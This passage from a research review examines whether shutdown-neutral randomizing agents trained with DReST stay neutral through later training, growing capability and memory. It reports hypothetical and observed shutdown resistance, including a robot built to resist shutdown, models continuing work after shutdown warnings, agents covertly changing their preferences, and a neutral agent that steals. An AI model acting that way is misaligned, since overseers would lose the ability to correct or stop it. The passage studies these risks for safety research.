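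The most harmful stage of training seems to depend on the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through the same three stages. The Think version lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct version lost most of its variety during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. A later reinforcement learning stage restored roughly 5% of what the Think version had lost. Little variety was left by then, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning would preserve a fresh mixture.

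### Averaging the weights with an earlier checkpoint

If later training damages the mixture, developers who kept the earlier model can try to recover it without more training. Dang and colleagues tested weight interpolation, known as WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of two versions of a model:

new weights = ½ × early weights + ½ × late weights.

One study fine-tuned small models on worked mathematical solutions for ten passes. Accuracy on a single try kept rising, but the chance of solving a problem in many tries peaked early and then fell, as the models converged on one line of reasoning per question. Averaging the last checkpoint with one from the end of the first pass almost completely restored the many-try results and also raised single-try accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature couldn't do this, because it made the answers less accurate as well as more varied. Reinforcement learning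 that started from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

If the change between checkpoints is small enough for logits to vary linearly with the weights, averaging the two halves the change in the log-odds. A clinic model that had gone from 50/50 to 99/1 would return only to about 91/9. To get back to 60/40, the developers would have to give the earlier model about 91% of the weight in the average, which would undo most of what the later training had taught.

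Dang and colleagues' near-complete recovery is consistent with this, because they measured whether an answer turns up at least once in several tries, which is easier to restore. An answer with a 1% probability turns up at least once in 32 tries 28% of the time, and one with a 9% probability does so 95% of the time. Weight averaging can keep a rare answer from disappearing, but it restores exact proportions poorly.

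### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would train models to produce a mixture, then change the training and keep measuring the split. To be informative, it needs at least two ways of creating the same starting split. One set of models would learn it through DReST. Another would learn it from examples, perhaps with the method of Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 12 models to draw random numbers from stated distributions, and the typical error on unfamiliar distributions fell by a factor of two to four. Some of those models got worse at arithmetic, so the researchers would need to match the two sets' starting accuracy as well as their splits.

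Each model would then go through all five kinds of later training, with several seeds and an equal number of updates. Some of the arms need to be divided further:

- With equal rewards, one version of the task should have almost no failures and another should have about 10%. The calculations predict faster drift in the second.
- With unequal rewards, the gap should be 0.01 in some runs and 0.1 in others, both with and without GRPO's normalization.
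- The KL penalty should use the mixed model as its reference in one arm and the model from before mixture training in another.
- For unrelated data, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning should reach the same score on the new task, and the researchers should record how far each moves the model.

Two controls would help interpret the results. A model that gets no further training would show how much the measured split varies by chance. A model trained to produce a fixed behaviour, such as ending each reply with a booking number, would show whether mixtures fade faster than other trained behaviour.

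The main measure should be the split on each prompt. If unrelated training pushed half the prompts to 90/10 and the other half to 10/90, the overall count would still be even. That might not matter to the clinic, since both days would still fill up, but an agent trained to be neutral about shutdown would now strongly prefer one option in every situation. A preference for whichever option is listed first can also cancel out when both orders are counted together, so each order needs its own count.

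The eight answers per prompt that Cullen and colleagues sampled would be too few to measure the split. With 256 answers, the standard error on an even split is about 3 percentage points. The log-odds summarize the split better than entropy, which barely changes between 50/50 and 60/40. Moussa and colleagues' retention measure, the share of the original strategies that a model still produces, would be a useful addition but can't replace the split, because a 99/1 policy has a 72% chance of producing both outcomes in 128 tries and so would often score 100%.

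Suppose the researchers decide in advance that a prompt has kept its mixture if the split stays within 60/40. These results would then count for and against survival:

| Later training | For survival | Against survival |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture reward continues | Nearly all prompts stay within 60/40 | The split drifts although the reward still favors balance |
| Equal rewards | Prompts stay within 60/40 over a run of normal length | Most prompts collapse, even when failures are rare |
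| Unequal rewards | DReST models lose the mixture more slowly than models taught by example | Both lose it at the speed the reward gap predicts |
| Unequal rewards with a KL penalty | The split settles where the formula predicts, or closer to even | The policy collapses well past the predicted split |
| Unrelated data | The mixture changes no more than the fixed habit does | The mixture fades while the habit and benchmark scores hold |

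The most interesting comparison is under unequal rewards. The calculations treat a DReST model like any other model with the same split, so they predict that both will collapse at the same rate. If the DReST models collapsed more slowly, DReST training would have taught them something more durable than a pair of equal logits. The researchers could then switch the DReST reward back on and count the steps until the split recovers. If it recovered much faster than it was first learned, that would mean the later training had suppressed the mixture without erasing it.

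## Does greater capability make randomizing more or less stable?

A mixture that lasts in today's models might not last in more capable ones. Larger models may vary their answers less, although better reasoning should help a model randomize at a stated probability on request. An agent that can remember and plan may have a reason to stop randomizing.

### Model size and variety

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 open-ended requests. The researchers sampled ten answers to each request and used a classifier trained on human judgments to count how many were meaningfully different. Two stories with the same plot but different names counted as one answer.

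| Family | Models, smallest first | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 5.66, 3.25, 3.03 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B | 6.74, 5.10, 5.24, 2.49, 3.20 |
| Command R | R7B, R, R+ | 3.58, 2.68, 2.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 2.83, 2.81, 2.25 |
| GPT-4o | mini, full | 2.65, 2.88 |

The smallest open models gave the most varied answers, but the trend isn't smooth, and GPT-4o reverses it. All of these models had been through post-training, which can remove most of the variety in a model's answers without changing its size, as happened with the Tulu 3 models. The Llama models come from three releases. The 70B model is from the latest and gave less varied answers than the larger 405B model, so differences in post-training may matter as much as size.

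Some of the small models' variety also comes from worse answers. Zhang and colleagues calculated a second score that rewards answers for being both new and good. Llama's 1B model scored 2.81 and the 8B model scored 3.76, even though the 1B model gave more distinct answers.

Yu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a 3B and a 7B model with the same reinforcement learning methods. Under four of the five methods, the 7B model kept a smaller share of its solution strategies than the 3B model did, by two to five percentage points. With one run per method, this is only weak evidence that size itself makes the loss worse.

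Greater capability could also slow the loss of randomness. When two outcomes earn the same reward, failures widen any gap between their probabilities, so a model that rarely fails should drift more slowly. This wouldn't help if the rewards differed, and a stronger model might be better at finding small differences in a reward model's scores.

### Can a model produce a probability on request?

A model that doesn't randomize by default may also randomize poorly when asked. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked repeatedly to flip a coin answered heads 85% of the time. In similar tests, when the researchers ruled out the value the model chose most often, the model avoided it but concentrated on another one.

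Stating the probabilities made the imbalance worse. For a 70/30 choice, the gap between the two logits should be 0.85. It was 6.5 before the researchers added the instruction and 14.75 afterwards, so the odds rose from about 670 to 1 to about 2.5 million to 1. To reach 70/30, they would have needed a temperature of about 17, but the interface allowed at most 2.

Asking for many answers at once causes a different problem. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked five models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When a model gave ten answers in one response, the number of 1s varied too little. With a probability of 0.45, particular totals came up extremely often, though even the most common total would occur only 24% of the time in truly random draws. The models were in effect filling a quota, which would suit the clinic but could be exploited by an opponent who saw the earlier answers.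 For this reason, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), a benchmark of 11 models on 15 distributions, notes that a list written in one response can't show whether a model can sample independently.

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) presents a prompt that has the model write a random string and then compute its choice from that string. This largely solves the problem for capable models. The table shows the results for a coin that should land heads 30% of the time. The error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target, multiplied by 1,000.

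| Model | Error when asked directly | Error with a random string |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 117 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 86 | 13.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary random number generator | 1.9 | – |

When asked directly, GPT-4o apparently never answered heads in 1,000 trials. Its error was exactly what a model would get by always answering tails, and it didn't vary between batches. With a random string, DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate as a random number generator. The models did better on a fair coin, where QwQ-32B was close to the generator even without the string.

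The method works because small amounts of randomness accumulate. A model will often add up the numerical codes of the string's characters and take the remainder after dividing by some number. For an even split, it only needs to know whether the total is odd or even. Suppose each character's code is even with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The probability that the sum of n codes is even is then

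½ + ½ × 0.4ⁿ.

This is 70% for one character but 50.5% for five. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result, and a second theorem allows the characters to depend on one another if the model uses a suitable hash function. Both theorems require the string to be unpredictable enough, because a model that always wrote the same string would always make the same choice, however complicated the string looked.

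This skill seems to improve with capability. Models below about 8 billion parameters often failed to do the arithmetic, and longer reasoning made one 32B model's random integers more uniform. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even when it used a random string to choose its moves and lost when it chose them without one.

### Using an external random number generator

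The clinic could avoid the arithmetic by giving its model a random number generator. The model would request a number between 0 and 1, offer Tuesday if the number is below 0.5, and offer Thursday otherwise. The mixture would then come from the generator, so the model's weights would only need to store a nearly deterministic rule.

Such a rule withstands small changes much better than an even split. In the earlier example, a shift of 1 in the logit gap turned a 50/50 split into 73/27. Suppose instead that the model follows the generator 99% of the time. After the same shift toward Tuesday, it offers Tuesday 99.6% of the time when the number corresponds to Tuesday and 2.7% of the time when the number corresponds to Thursday, so the overall split is 51/49.

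But training can also teach the model to stop using the generator. If Tuesday earns 1 and Thursday earns 0.9, using the generator earns 0.95 on average, while skipping it and offering Tuesday earns 1. Under the same softmax calculation as before, a model that starts by using the generator 99% of the time would use it half the time after about 1,080 units of time. A model with an even split stored in its weights would go from 50/50 to 99/1 in half that time. So the generator slows the loss of randomness, but the reward still favors dropping the generator. A penalty on each tool call would have the same effect even if both days earned the same.

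To prevent this, the developers could make the draw outside the model and check that the offer matches it. The mixture would then no longer depend on what the model had learned, but this works only for choices the developers can identify and control in advance.

### What happens when an agent can remember

An agent with memory may have a reason to replace random choice with a plan. Thornley notes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that DReST requires agents that can't observe or remember the lengths they chose earlier.

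With a log of its choices, the agent in the earlier example with 32 mini-episodes could earn almost a fifth more than by choosing at random. Even without a log, it could do better than chance if each task had a visible number, by choosing the longer trajectory on even-numbered tasks and the shorter one on odd-numbered tasks.

This agent would split its choices evenly overall, but anyone who knew the task number could predict its choice. By Thornley's behavioural definition, it would prefer the longer trajectory on every even-numbered task, so the argument that it won't give anything up to delay shutdown would no longer apply to those tasks.

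Memory could matter even if an agent gained it only after training. There would be no DReST reward left to exploit, but the log would still be part of the model's input, and models can use such a record to vary their answers. When Zhang and colleagues showed three models their previous answers and asked for a different one, the models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers.

Cullen and colleagues' agents had no such record, so their experiments don't show how memory would affect the agents' behavior. A simple test would be to give a DReST-trained model a log of ten short trajectories and measure whether it starts to favor long ones.

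### Would an agent complete its own preferences?

The POST agent described earlier chooses at random between a short and a long trajectory, and still does so if the long one improves slightly. Economists call such preferences incomplete. John Wentworth once argued that nothing was inherently wrong with them, but he and Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by committing itself to complete ones.

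In their example, John and David share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others.

Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability one half, and then receive a single offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. They accept only the trade from mushroom to pepperoni. If John also agrees to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to trade anchovy for pepperoni, the results change:

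| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each can veto any trade | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| With the agreement | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The probability of anchovy is the same, and the remaining probability has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which John and David both prefer. If pepperoni offers were three times as common as anchovy offers, David would have to accept them only a third of the time to keep anchovy at 50%. The agreement therefore sometimes has to be random, but once they settle its terms, they have a complete ranking of the three pizzas.

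A POST agent's preferences have the same structure. A short trajectory corresponds to anchovy, a better long trajectory to pepperoni, and a worse long trajectory to mushroom. If the agent completed its preferences, it would have a fixed ranking of long and short trajectories, and might then use resources to delay or cause shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences can't make agents safe to shut down unless someone finds a way around their argument.

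They present the argument as an informal sketch and list several problems with it. John and David ignore future trades when they accept or refuse an offer, but plan ahead when they make the agreement. The value they place on each pizza may change as they learn which trades are available. John and David may also disagree about which offers are likely, in which case there may be no agreement that suits both.

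POST agents also choose at random where John and David would refuse to trade. In the example, random choice would lead to 12.5% mushroom, 50% anchovy and 37.5% pepperoni. That is half the benefit of the agreement, so the agents would gain less from completing their preferences, but they would still gain something.

Wentworth and Lorell note that a designer or gradient descent could optimize the agent's preferences beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to complete them itself. Later training that rewards total coins would complete a POST agent's preferences even if the agent never thought about them.

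### Thornley's replies

Thornley first addresses exploitation. An agent that always chose at random when it lacked a preference could lose out over a series of trades. If it held pepperoni and was offered anchovy and then mushroom, it would end up with mushroom a quarter of the time, even though it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. To avoid this, the agent can make a plan and keep to it, for example by refusing mushroom if it gave up pepperoni earlier. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present preferences in this way. Thornley answers that developers only need to train an agent to behave like this, whether or not the behavior is rational.

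This shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without completing its preferences, though it might still gain from a commitment like John and David's. Developers also have to be careful about what the agent remembers. To keep to a plan, the agent needs some memory of its earlier choices within a trajectory, but DReST requires it not to know which lengths it chose in earlier trajectories.

The second reply is that a deployed agent's preferences would already be complete over the choices it actually faces. A competent agent never assigns a probability of exactly zero to any trajectory length, because no later evidence could raise that probability, so it always chooses between gambles over the same set of lengths. Thornley proves that, under several further conditions, a POST agent ranks all such gambles. It adds up the value it expects at each length and ignores how likely each length is.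 It therefore prefers an action that yields 1 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late to one that yields 0 and 2, whatever the probabilities.

If this is right, a deployed agent doesn't need to randomize. Random choice in training is a way to teach the agent to ignore the probability of shutdown, and its safety depends on whether it continues to do so.

Thornley acknowledges that the agent could still have reasons to commit itself in advance. In one example, an agent has earned $2 by the time it might shut down. If a coin toss then goes badly, the agent keeps running but earns nothing more. If the toss goes well, it could earn another $3 but will probably shut down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the toss goes well. This raises its expected earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 in the cases where it keeps running and leaves them unchanged in the cases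 where it shuts down. The agent would therefore build the robot if doing so cost nothing.

Thornley replies that such commitments use up resources, and shows that the agent wouldn't build the robot for $1. By the same calculation, it would build one that cost less than about 42 cents. More capable agents can probably make commitments using fewer resources, so this protection may weaken as capability grows.

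Similar problems could lead an agent to change its own preferences. Thornley expects this to be difficult and resource-intensive too, and argues that the agent would use whichever method took the fewest resources. Because it wouldn't spend resources to avoid early shutdown, it wouldn't spend them to hide what it was doing, and its overseers could probably notice and intervene. The argument is weak if the method that takes the fewest resources happens to be hidden. In that case, Thornley expects the agent mostly to commit to shutting itself down after anything but the best news, which would be fairly harmless.

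The steps in this debate have very different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| With a fixed reward and full observation, some deterministic policy is optimal | Proof |
| DReST produces random choice when agents can't see their earlier choices | Tests in small grids and on short written prompts |
| An agent gains by completing its preferences | Informal argument, no test |
| An agent can keep incomplete preferences by sticking to a plan | Possible in principle, no test with DReST agents |
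| A competent agent gives every trajectory length some probability | Assumption |
| An agent with no preference between lengths won't pay to change their probabilities | Assumption. In tests, DReST training made models pay less often but didn't stop them from paying |
| Given these assumptions and several others, the agent ignores the probability of each length | Proof |
| Resisting shutdown almost always costs the agent something | Assumption |

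### What neutrality costs a capable agent

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that POST makes agents much less effective. If a short trajectory earned 2 coins and a long one earned 100, an agent that chose each half the time would average 51. The loss has no upper limit, because the agent would keep choosing at random however much the longer trajectory earned.

According to Thornley, a deployed agent wouldn't choose at random like this, but ignoring the probability of shutdown has a drawback. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of continuing if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals, so the expected totals are $100 and $3. A neutral agent steals, because theft pays $1 more whether or not shutdown follows. Thornley accepts this drawback, but points out that people could still shut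 the agent down and train it to care about not stealing.

Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a study in which the three most capable of thirteen models kept working after a shutdown warning in 88 to 95% of runs. In a follow-up by other researchers, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told how to shut themselves down. The paper argues that such results are too limited to show that catastrophic shutdown failures would be hard to prevent.

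The gains an agent misses by ignoring the probability of shutdown also affect whether its neutrality would last. If developers later reward the agent for its total results, those missed gains will lower its reward, and training will push against its neutrality. The push would probably be strongest for the most capable agents, because they could achieve the most with extra time.
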